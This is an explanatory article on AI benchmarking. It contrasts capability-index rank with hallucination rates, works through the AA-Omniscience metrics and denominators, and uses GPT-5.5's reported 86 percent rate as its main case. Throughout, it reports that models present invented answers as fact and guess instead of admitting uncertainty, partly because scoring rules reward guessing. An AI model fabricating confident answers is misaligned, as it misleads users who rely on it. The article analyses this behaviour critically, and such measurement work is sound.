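# Reliability versus benchmark rank: why top-ranked AI models can have high hallucination rates

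## What a capability index measures and what a hallucination rate measures

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can rank first in overall capability and also be among the most likely to invent an answer when it doesn't know one. One example is OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked the model first on its Intelligence Index and reported a hallucination rate of 86 percent (*OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model*, 2026).

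A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and a capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The Intelligence Index is the capability index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. The 86 percent comes from AA-Omniscience, one of the firm's tests, and is a share of the questions GPT-5.5 failed to get right, not of all the questions. On those it failed, it gave a wrong answer 86 percent of the time and otherwise gave a partly correct answer or admitted that it did not know.

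### Building a capability index

The builder of a capability index chooses benchmarks, puts their scores on one scale and takes a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out the rules for version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, which draws on nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The coding category's 25 percent is split between FrontierCode 2.0, in which a model changes the code of real open-source projects (15 percent), and Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks (10 percent).

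Most scores already run from 0 to 100 percent, but a few tests produce an Elo rating, the chess system that ranks players by their results against one another. For one such test, Artificial Analysis has used the conversion (Elo − 500) / 2000, which turns a rating of 1,500 into 0.5. Because a lower hallucination rate is better, the index uses 1 minus the rate. These constants and the weights are choices, and small changes to them could reorder models with close scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57.

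The research institute Epoch AI builds its index without choosing weights by hand. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce the known results, in their case 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that never took the same test. Its price is the assumption that one number captures a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues say outright is false and adopt for simplicity. The misfit shows in places: Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench,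 which involves images. A habit of guessing would end up in the same place, as a gap between predicted and actual score on some particular benchmark, and the single number would hide it.

Both kinds of index use the scoring rules of their component tests, and most of those rules treat a wrong answer and an abstention (declining to answer or saying "I don't know") the same. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine give credit for a correct response and none for a wrong one or "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, "I don't know" may still score below a passable answer that contains a hallucination. Under the usual rule, a guess can gain a point but never lose one, as Kalai and colleagues prove formally.

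The rule is more reasonable for code than it sounds, because failed tests reveal the error, whereas a wrong date has no visible sign that it is wrong.

### Five measures from one set of answers

To tell guessing from knowing, a test has to record more than right and wrong. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of 6,000 short factual questions from fields such as law, health, business and software. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and a second language model sorts each response into one of four classes. One question concerns the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place:

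- **Correct:** "24.8", which matches the reference answer.
- **Partly correct:** "25", which is accurate but not at the level of detail the question requires.
- **Incorrect:** "28.0".
- **Not attempted:** a response that the model is not certain without checking a source.

Write c, p, i and a for the number of responses in each class, in that order, and n for their total. Five measures follow:

- Accuracy = c / n
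- Incorrect share = i / n
- Error among attempts = i / (c + p + i)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / n

Jackson and colleagues first published the net score as the Omniscience Index. It runs from −100 to 100, and a score of 0 means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones.

Take two invented models and 100 questions, with no partly correct answers. Model A answers nearly everything. Model B abstains on almost half.

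| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 45 |
| Incorrect | 45 | 10 |
| Not attempted | 5 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% |
| Incorrect share | 45% | 10% |
| Error among attempts | 47% | 18% |
| Hallucination rate | 90% | 18% |
| Net score | 5 | 35 |

A leads on accuracy and B on every other measure. (B's two figures of 18 percent match only because B has as many abstentions as correct answers.) B gives 5 fewer right answers than A and 35 fewer wrong ones. Which model scores higher depends on the wrong-answer penalty, k, which is the number of points a test deducts for an incorrect answer when a correct one earns 1 and an abstention 0. A scores 50 − 45k and B scores 45 − 10k, so B is ahead when k exceeds one seventh. A user has reason to prefer A only if they think a wrong answer does less than a seventh as much harm as a right answer does good. Accuracy is the score with k at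 0, and net score is the score with k at 1.

The hallucination rate is the easiest of the five to misread, because its denominator excludes correct answers. Suppose a third model answers 80 questions correctly, gets 18 wrong and abstains on 2. Its hallucination rate is 90 percent (18 of 20), the same as A's, though it gave fewer than half as many false answers. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it lacks the correct answer. To estimate how often a user will run into a false answer, use the incorrect share.

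Other tests use the term "hallucination rate" for a different fraction. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages and used the term for error among attempts, as defined in the list above. By that measure, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, had a rate of 48 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 45 percent. But the Llama model refused 83 percent of the questions, while GPT-4o refused only 4 percent. With Artificial Analysis' denominator, the same responses give rates of about 9 percent for the Llama model and 91 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also answered 53 percent of all the questions correctly, compared with 9 percent for the Llama model. Both fractions are valid, but a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

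Net score also has a weakness, because a model that abstained from every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. They say this is rare in practice, and the model that abstained most still attempted 42 percent of the questions.

The line between "incorrect" and "not attempted" is also partly a grading choice. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of 4,326 short questions that counts a wrong answer as incorrect even when the model hedges it. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark with the same design, is stricter and also counts as incorrect any vague response or false claim that no record exists. Stricter grading moves responses from "not attempted" (a) to "incorrect" (i), which worsens every measure in the list except accuracy.

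Which model ranks first depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, lists Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy (68 percent), Gemini 4 Carbon with the highest net score (54), and Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate (4 percent). None of the three led the Intelligence Index when its version 5 launched, and Argon scored 50 on it, eight points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

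### Closed-book, grounded and long-answer tests

AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA are closed-book tests, so the model has no documents, search or other tools and must answer from what it learned in training. A grounded test supplies a source, or has the model cite one, and checks whether the source supports the answer. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses RAGTruth as a grounded test. RAGTruth marks the unsupported words in answers that models wrote from retrieved documents.

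The same answer can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and a user who asks where, according to the document, the games took place. A model that answers "Paris" is factually correct but contradicts the document, so it fails the grounded test. They also would not count every factual error as a hallucination. If a model's training data ends in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games, its answer is out of date but consistent with its training data, so they would call it a failure of factuality rather than a hallucination. AA-Omniscience, by contrast, counts an answer as incorrect if it disagrees with the reference answer, whatever the training data contained.

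Bang and colleagues also built a closed-book test with questions about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore with a plausible made-up name. Any description of the shop is a hallucination, so the only good response is to decline.

Long answers need a different procedure because a single paragraph can mix true and false claims. In the long-answer part of *HalluLens*, a language model first splits each response into small checkable claims. A search then finds the most relevant Wikipedia passages, and a model judges whether they support each claim. The share of supported claims is the precision. A model could get high precision by writing one safe sentence, so Bang and colleagues also measure the number of supported claims in an answer against a target of 32. Claude 3 Haiku had the second-highest precision of the 13 models tested, at 65 percent, but the second-lowest score on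 the count of claims, at 59 percent. Because several steps depend on a language model's judgement, the result is less certain than a match against a one-word reference answer.

Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that does well on short questions also writes accurate long answers. A low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience should not be taken as evidence that a model's summaries or research reports are accurate.

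### Calibration, abstention and facts that reasoning cannot reach

A model can abstain sensibly only if something in it tracks how likely it is to be right. Calibration is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast. Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. They asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, and the 2024 models consistently overstated it. They also asked a model the same question 100 times to see whether the answers it repeated most often were also most often right. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the frequency of an answer came close to matching its accuracy.

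A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate. It may accurately estimate that its best guess has a one in ten chance of being right and still give that guess, because nothing in its training or instructions made it abstain. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose testing behaviour directly. The test instructions state a confidence threshold, and the model should answer when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstain when it is below.

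A model capable enough to lead an index will also make some kinds of errors less often. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained largely by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Reasoning was enough here because the question contained all the information needed to answer it.

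Their other example is Adam Kalai's own birthday. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. A birthday can't be derived from other facts, so unless the training text contained it often enough for the model to learn it, the model has to choose among 365 dates, of which 364 are wrong. Kalai and colleagues give a rough lower bound for this kind of error. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only learned to imitate that text should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. When a model never learned a fact, longer reasoning can at best lead it to answer "I don't know".

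In version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, evaluations that let the model use tools, such as running code and reading the error messages, carry 70 percent of the weight. AA-Omniscience, which allows no tools, carries 15 percent. A developer could therefore raise a model's index score substantially by improving its programming and tool use, even if the model recalled no more facts in a closed-book test and was no better at judging when to abstain.

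## GPT-5.5: first on the Intelligence Index with an 86 percent hallucination rate

In April 2026, OpenAI gave early access to GPT-5.5 to Artificial Analysis, which tested it at five levels of reasoning effort. At the highest level, xhigh, GPT-5.5 scored 60 on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for second at 57, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more*. Until then, the three companies had shared first place.

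GPT-5.5 also had the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis had recorded on AA-Omniscience, at 57 percent. Its hallucination rate was 86 percent, compared with 36 percent for Opus 4.7 and 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 trailed both models on net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. In the April results of Jackson and colleagues, Gemini scored 33, Opus scored 26 and GPT-5.5 scored 20.

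OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* notes that AA-Omniscience was one of the ten tests in the index. GPT-5.5 scored 14 points higher on it than GPT-5.4, its largest gain on any component, so the test that showed how often GPT-5.5 guesses also helped it reach first place. Artificial Analysis attributed the gain mostly to better knowledge and partly to a modest improvement in hallucination. The Decoder nonetheless concluded that GPT-5.5 looked more like a step backward at admitting uncertainty, which is fair when it is compared with Opus and Gemini but not with GPT-5.4.

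### How Artificial Analysis built AA-Omniscience

The 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that matter in professional work rather than trivia, and they estimate that the six domains account for 44 percent of US wages.

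An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions. It took facts from authoritative documents, such as official software documentation, and turned them into questions with one short answer (a name, date, number or place). It then revised or discarded questions that were ambiguous or depended on a particular document. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer is a fact about a web page and not about Python.

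Jackson and colleagues also tested each question on models from several companies and used the results to make the final set hard enough. They released 600 of the questions and kept the other 5,400 private so that developers couldn't train their models on the whole test.

The prompt contains the topic and an instruction to give only the answer. A model that doesn't know, or needs more context or tools, should say so, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, a Google model, grades each response. Jackson and colleagues chose it because its grades matched human grades more closely than those of three other candidates, including GPT-5. Each model takes the test once. When they repeated the test ten times for a sample of models, the net scores barely changed.

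From these grades Artificial Analysis publishes three measures: accuracy, the hallucination rate and the net score.

### The first results, in November 2025

When Artificial Analysis launched the test, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The table gives the published accuracy and hallucination rate of four models, and the number of incorrect answers per 100 questions calculated from those two figures.

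| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Incorrect per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions than Grok 4, which lowered its net score to about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus came first overall. It gave slightly fewer right answers than either model but far fewer wrong ones.

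Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 26 percent in the paper. (The launch announcement by Jackson and colleagues gives both 26 and 28 percent.) It answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but had a better net score, about −6. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such a model may be especially useful with a search engine, because a model that recognizes when it lacks a fact can look it up. The test was closed-book, so it didn't measure whether Haiku would do this.

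The top model also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science, so a hospital and a law firm would have had reason to choose different models.

### Thirty-seven wrong answers in 100

According to the published figures, GPT-5.5 answered an average of 57 out of every 100 questions correctly. It answered 86 percent of the other 43 incorrectly, or about 37. The remaining 6 responses were partly correct or contained no answer. Subtracting the 37 incorrect answers from the 57 correct ones gives 20, the published net score.

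The same can be done for its two rivals. In March, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy as 55 percent. Opus 4.7's accuracy follows from its other two figures. If c is the number of correct answers per 100 questions, then c − 0.36 × (100 − c) = 26, which makes c about 46.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57 | 46 | 55 |
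| Incorrect | 37 | 20 | 22 |
| Partly correct or not attempted | 6 | 34 | 23 |
| Hallucination rate | 86% | 36% | 50% |
| Error among attempts | 39% | 30% | 29% |
| Net score | 20 | 26 | 33 |

The error rates for attempted answers assume that no answers were partly correct. If some were, the true rates are a little lower, though GPT-5.5's can't be below 37 percent.

On a test built to be hard, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 37 percent of the questions, not 86 percent. Its hallucination rate was 2.4 times that of Opus 4.7, but it gave only about 1.9 times as many wrong answers. Even so, someone who relied on GPT-5.5 for this kind of question without checking would be misled more than a third of the time.

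Many readers overlooked that the 86 percent hallucination rate is a share of only the responses that were not correct. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* described the model as wrong "nearly nine times out of ten" outside its training data and claimed that it produced 1.51 false answers for every correct one. The second figure comes from dividing 86 by 57, which is invalid because the 57 percent is a share of all responses. Per 100 questions, the model gave 57 correct answers and about 37 false ones (86 percent of the remaining 43), or about 0.65 false answers for every correct one.

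The article made a second mistake in its comparison with Claude. It used an accuracy of about 57 percent for Opus 4.7 and calculated 0.63 false answers per correct one, but the figures in the table give 0.43. GPT-5.5 therefore produced about 1.5 times as many false answers per correct answer as Opus, not nearly 2.4 times as many, as the article reported.

The newsletter The Batch had earlier made a related error. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* defined the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reported 54 percent accuracy and an 88 percent hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Under that definition, the two figures could not total more than 100 percent, yet they add up to 142. The Batch's later article, *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, uses the correct denominator. So does the newsletter writer Zieminski, who warned readers that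 the figure is not 86 percent of all answers.

Some researchers use all questions as the denominator. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), for example, defines the hallucination rate this way, which gives GPT-5.5 a rate of 37 percent on AA-Omniscience.

### How the rate can rise without any new false answers

Learning new facts can raise a model's hallucination rate. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions and gets 400 right, gets 300 wrong and abstains on 300. Its hallucination rate is 300 / 600, or 50 percent. After training on more data, it correctly answers 200 of the questions it used to abstain on. It now has 600 right, 300 wrong and 100 abstentions, so its hallucination rate is 300 / 400, or 75 percent.

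The new model gives the same 300 wrong answers as the old one and 200 more right ones, so no user is worse off. Its net score rises from 10 to 30, and the share of its attempted answers that are wrong falls from 43 to 33 percent. The hallucination rate rises only because the abstentions that became correct answers are no longer counted in the denominator.

Something similar happened between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5's hallucination rate in November 2025 was 81 percent and GPT-5.5's in April 2026 was 86 percent, which looks like a decline in reliability. But the number of wrong answers per 100 questions fell from about 49 to 37, while the number of right ones rose from 39 to 57. Partly correct answers and abstentions together fell from about 12 to 6, and because they fell proportionally more than the wrong answers did, the rate went up. (The comparison is between GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5.5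 at xhigh.)

A model with a higher hallucination rate can also give fewer wrong answers than a model with a lower one. In June 2026 a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers, worked this out for Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z AI. Opus had the higher hallucination rate, 36 percent against 28, but also the higher accuracy, 47 percent against 25. As a result, it answered about 19 percent of all the questions wrong, compared with about 21 percent for GLM-5.2.

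Another commenter in the same thread suggested a further way that knowledge might raise the rate. A knowledgeable model fails to answer only the hardest questions correctly, and those may also be the ones where gaps in knowledge are hardest to detect. This is plausible, and it would make the rate partly unfair to knowledgeable models.

It probably doesn't account for GPT-5.5, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same accuracy, 55 percent, so it failed to answer about as many questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to half of those questions, while GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 86 percent of the ones it didn't get right. The two models may have missed different questions, but a gap this wide more likely comes from how readily each one guesses.

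The choice of denominator matters much less when models have equal accuracy. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests models with questions drawn from a database of linked facts. Two small models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, each gave a suitable description of the subject in 38.8 percent of their responses. Llama abstained more and hallucinated on 30 percent of all questions, compared with 59 percent for Gemma. With Artificial Analysis' denominator, the rates would be about 49 and 96 percent, so Llama's rate is about half of Gemma's either way. When accuracies are far apart, as with Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, the choice of denominator can change which model has the lower rate.

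Lucky guesses also distort the rate. Suppose a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions, guesses at the rest and gets 5 of those right. The grader counts those 5 as correct, so they drop out of the rate's denominator. The hallucination rate therefore only approximates how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Lucky guesses should be rare when the answer is an obscure name and more common when it is a year or a small number.

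### Low rates from models that rarely answer

In September 2026, the results page of Jackson and colleagues listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest hallucination rate of all the models tested, at 1 percent. The model comes from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB and is small enough to run on a laptop. In May it had scored 17.9 on the Intelligence Index, well below half of GPT-5.5's score in April.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports that MiniCPM5-1B declined the vast majority of the questions, which explains its hallucination rate of 1 percent. Together with its net score of −1, that rate implies about one wrong answer per 100 questions and hardly any right ones.

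A user on the model's download page asked how it could beat the largest models in the world. OpenBMB replied that many of the questions were too hard for a model of this size, and that its hallucination rate was low because it often refused to answer, not because it knew the answers. The company had left the result out of its own list of benchmark scores for that reason, and it advised reading the rate together with accuracy and the share of questions attempted.

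Refusing was still the better behaviour, because MiniCPM5-1B seldom misleads anyone, even though it is useless as a source of facts. Other models of about that size attempted a large share of the questions and had net scores between −70 and −89, which means nearly all their answers were false.

A model can have a low hallucination rate even when most of its answers are wrong, as a larger model in the same series did. MiniCPM5-2B attempted 29 percent of the questions and got 8 percent right, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Its hallucination rate was 22 percent, far below GPT-5.5's. But about 20 of the 29 answers it gave per 100 questions were wrong, an error rate of around 70 percent, compared with 39 percent for GPT-5.5.

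Too much abstention makes even capable models less useful. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. The paper recommends that when a model declines, it should at least tell the user where to find the answer.

Jackson and colleagues concede that deducting a full point for a wrong answer is harsh, and suggest that a later version could deduct half a point. With that penalty, the April scores would have been about 44 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 39 for GPT-5.5 and 36 for Opus 4.7, moving GPT-5.5 from third place to second. GPT-5.5 passes Opus once the penalty is below about 0.65 points, but it would need a penalty below about 0.13 to pass Gemini. Few people who look up legal or medical facts would consider a penalty that small sufficient.

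### Hard questions, a GPT-5 question writer and strict grading

Live in the Future also argued in the model's favour that AA-Omniscience asks about obscure facts that few users come across, so the result may not carry over to everyday tasks. Jackson and colleagues chose their sources for relevance to professional work, but a fact can be relevant and still be one that people seldom ask about. They also caution that their division of models into more and less reliable ones may not hold for easier or harder questions.

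The filter for difficulty affects the three published measures differently. If Artificial Analysis added 1,000 questions that every model answered correctly, accuracy and net scores would jump, but the hallucination rate would stay the same because its formula excludes correct answers. This is an advantage of the rate. For the same reason, most models' net scores fell in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions for version 1.1.

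The filter could still push the rate up in another way, because a question that several models have failed is more likely to have a tempting wrong answer, such as a better-known court case with a similar name. Models will probably give false answers more often on a set full of such questions than on unfamiliar questions in general. OpenAI used a different sample, made up of conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged factual errors. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that on this sample, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's.

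A GPT-5 agent wrote, revised and filtered the questions, and Jackson and colleagues accept that its phrasing could suit other models in the GPT-5 family. They propose using several companies' models in future. This bias does little to explain GPT-5.5's hallucination rate, since familiar phrasing, if it helped, should have helped the model to recall facts and perhaps to recognize which ones it lacked. The bias could matter more for GPT-5.5's first place on accuracy, where it led Gemini 3.1 Pro by only about two points. The launch results don't suggest a large advantage, since GPT-5 only tied with Grok 4.

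A model can't know facts published after its training ended, but fewer than 2 percent of the questions depend on information that first appeared in 2025. The test's focus on English is a more serious limitation. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-speaking countries, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would invent an answer about, for example, Brazilian tax law in Portuguese.

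The grading is strict in some respects and lenient in others. One example in the grader's instructions asks which version of NumPy, a Python library, first supported a certain feature. The reference answer is "1.5.0", and the grader must mark "1.5" as incorrect. Most programmers would call that answer incomplete, not a hallucination. In fairness to Jackson and colleagues, the question specifies the format x.y.z, as their general rule requires. But a model that answers "1.5" has recalled most of the fact, and the grader still counts its answer together with fabrications such as an invented court case.

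The grader is more lenient with hedged answers. In another example, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a certain philosophical thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the grader marks the answer "not attempted", so the model neither gains nor loses a point. The grade would have been the same if both names had been wrong. A model that tends to begin with "I'm not sure" can therefore guess without risking a penalty, while one that gives the same guess without hedging takes the full penalty if it is wrong. Because the prompt asks for the answer alone, a model that follows it literally will rarely hedge.

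Some of GPT-5.5's 37 wrong answers per 100 questions are probably of the "1.5" kind. The same rules apply to Gemini and Opus, so strict grading can't by itself explain why GPT-5.5 did so much worse. However, a model that attempts 94 questions has more chances to lose a point on format than one that attempts 66. One Hacker News commenter wanted the test repeated with a prompt telling models that "I don't know" is a useful answer. The AA-Omniscience prompt already comes close to that, and GPT-5.5 still answered nearly every question.

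## The Intelligence Index from version 3 to version 5: how much hallucination counts

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, it published the results beside its Intelligence Index but did not count them in the index, so an 86 percent hallucination rate would not have lowered a model's rank that month. The hallucination rate has since become 5 percent of the index, which is enough to decide first place when the top scores are close, but usually not otherwise.

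### From version 3 to version 4.3

Version 3, in use in November 2025, had ten benchmarks. Seven remained in the next version, including GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and SciCode (scientific programming). The other three were AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects). All ten gave credit for a right answer or a completed task, and none scored a wrong answer lower than no answer.

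When it launched AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis criticized this kind of scoring for rewarding guesses, but only for factual knowledge. It argued that a model should never make up a fact, but that an attempt at a new software feature can be useful even if it might not work. This argument supports penalizing wrong answers in one component but not in the coding tests, as every later version of the index has done.

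Version 4.0 followed in January 2026 and replaced the three tests just named with AA-Omniscience, GDPval-AA (tasks from 44 occupations) and CritPt (research-level physics), according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. Hallucination was part of the reason, but the old tests had also become so easy that they no longer separated the leading models well, which VentureBeat described as the main reason for the overhaul. The top score dropped from 73 to about 50, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took first place.

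Artificial Analysis (2026) published the full weights of version 4.1, in which AA-Omniscience supplied two components, accuracy at 8 percent and "non-hallucination" (1 minus the hallucination rate) at 4 percent. The index does not use the test's net score, which was the key metric at launch, and the weighted components can rank models differently than the net score does. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a net score of 13 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 10 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Gemini had higher accuracy (54 percent against 43) but also a higher hallucination rate (88 percent against 58). With the weights of version 4.1, these results would have been worth 4.8 index points for Gemini and 5.1 for Opus, which reverses their order.

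| Version | Launched in 2026 | Accuracy | Non-hallucination | Weight of private tests | First place at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June | 8% | 4% | 20% | Claude Fable 5 (60) |
| 4.2 | September | 10% | 5% | 40% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 4.3 | September | 10% | 5% | 45% | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (53) |
| 5.0 | October | 10% | 5% | 60% | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) |

How much hallucination counts has increased only once since version 4.1, in version 4.2. Artificial Analysis (2026) wanted a larger share of the index to rest on tests with private questions or answers, such as AA-Omniscience, and did not present the change as a judgement about hallucination.

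### The components of version 5.0

Artificial Analysis scores AA-Omniscience twice, so the nine evaluations of version 5.0 fill ten rows.

| Category | Evaluation | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Completes long office projects with many source files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Runs business workflows across simulated applications | 5% |
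| | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes command-line tasks | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carries out research workflows in a terminal | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1, accuracy | Recalls facts | 10% |
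| | AA-Omniscience v1.1, non-hallucination | Avoids wrong answers when it lacks the fact | 5% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answers expert-written questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 10% |

Non-hallucination is the only row in which a model gets credit for declining. One guardrail violation in AutomationBench-AA or one failed blocking check in FrontierCode reduces the score for that task to zero, but a model that declines the task also gets zero.

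HLE-Diamond has a slight opposite effect, because half of its 1,000 questions test knowledge without penalizing wrong answers. These questions and AA-Omniscience accuracy together make up 15 percent of the index, so recalling facts counts three times as much as not inventing them. Artificial Analysis reports that the two leading models at launch, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 78 percent on the reasoning half of HLE-Diamond, but 58 and 50 percent respectively on the knowledge half.

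Artificial Analysis calls the index a helpful synthesis of overall intelligence and is confident that no other metric compares language models more usefully. The firm runs the component tests itself with one method, which removes a common problem with developers' self-reported scores. It concedes that the index may not apply directly to every use and mainly tests English text. It tests speech and performance in other languages separately.

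Artificial Analysis's indices for particular professions show how much the right weight depends on the use. Its Finance & Accounting Index gives AA-Omniscience's business questions a weight of 30 percent, twice the test's weight in the Intelligence Index. It sets these weights by how often each ability comes up in the profession's real work.

### AA-Omniscience v1.1

Version 5.0 came with a new edition of the hallucination test, which has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and those it had made public, added new ones, and revised questions that were ambiguous or had errors.

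Net scores fell by 2 points on average, but the median fall was only 0.6, so a few models must have dropped much further than the rest. Some scores rose. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2 percent and a hallucination rate of 72.6 percent on the original test, which gives a net score of about 43. On v1.1 its accuracy is 68 percent and its net score is 46, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69 percent. That is nearly four points lower than in September, although the model did not change. A difference of a few points between a v1 rate and a v1.1 rate is therefore not evidence that one model guesses less than another.

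Artificial Analysis also released a new public sample of the questions. It reports that across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. Outsiders can use the sample to check a model, at least until developers begin to train on it.

### What a 5 percent weight is worth

Each percentage point cut from a model's hallucination rate adds 0.05 points to its index score. If a developer cut the rate from 92 to 51 percent, a drop of a size that has occurred between one model and its successor, the score would rise by 41 × 0.05, or about 2 points. With the 4 percent weight of version 4.1, it would have risen by about 1.6. The largest possible difference is 5 points, between a model that always answers wrongly when it lacks the fact and one that never does.

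Two points would have been enough to decide first place in October. One day after version 5.0 launched with Claude Opus 5.5 in the lead, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed it by 59 to 58, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Carbon's hallucination rate was 11 percent. Opus' rate can be estimated from its net score of 48 at the highest effort setting and its accuracy of 66 percent at the next-highest setting, both published by Artificial Analysis. If its accuracy was the same at both settings, 18 of the 34 responses per 100 that were not correct were wrong, a rate of 53 percent. If its accuracy was one point lower at the highest setting, the rate was 49 percent.

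Opus's hallucination rate was 50 percent, 39 points higher than Carbon's. This difference gave Carbon an advantage of almost 2 index points, twice its lead. Carbon lost some of that advantage on accuracy. Its net score and hallucination rate imply an accuracy of about 59 percent, about 7 points below Opus. Without the non-hallucination component, Opus would probably have stayed in first place.

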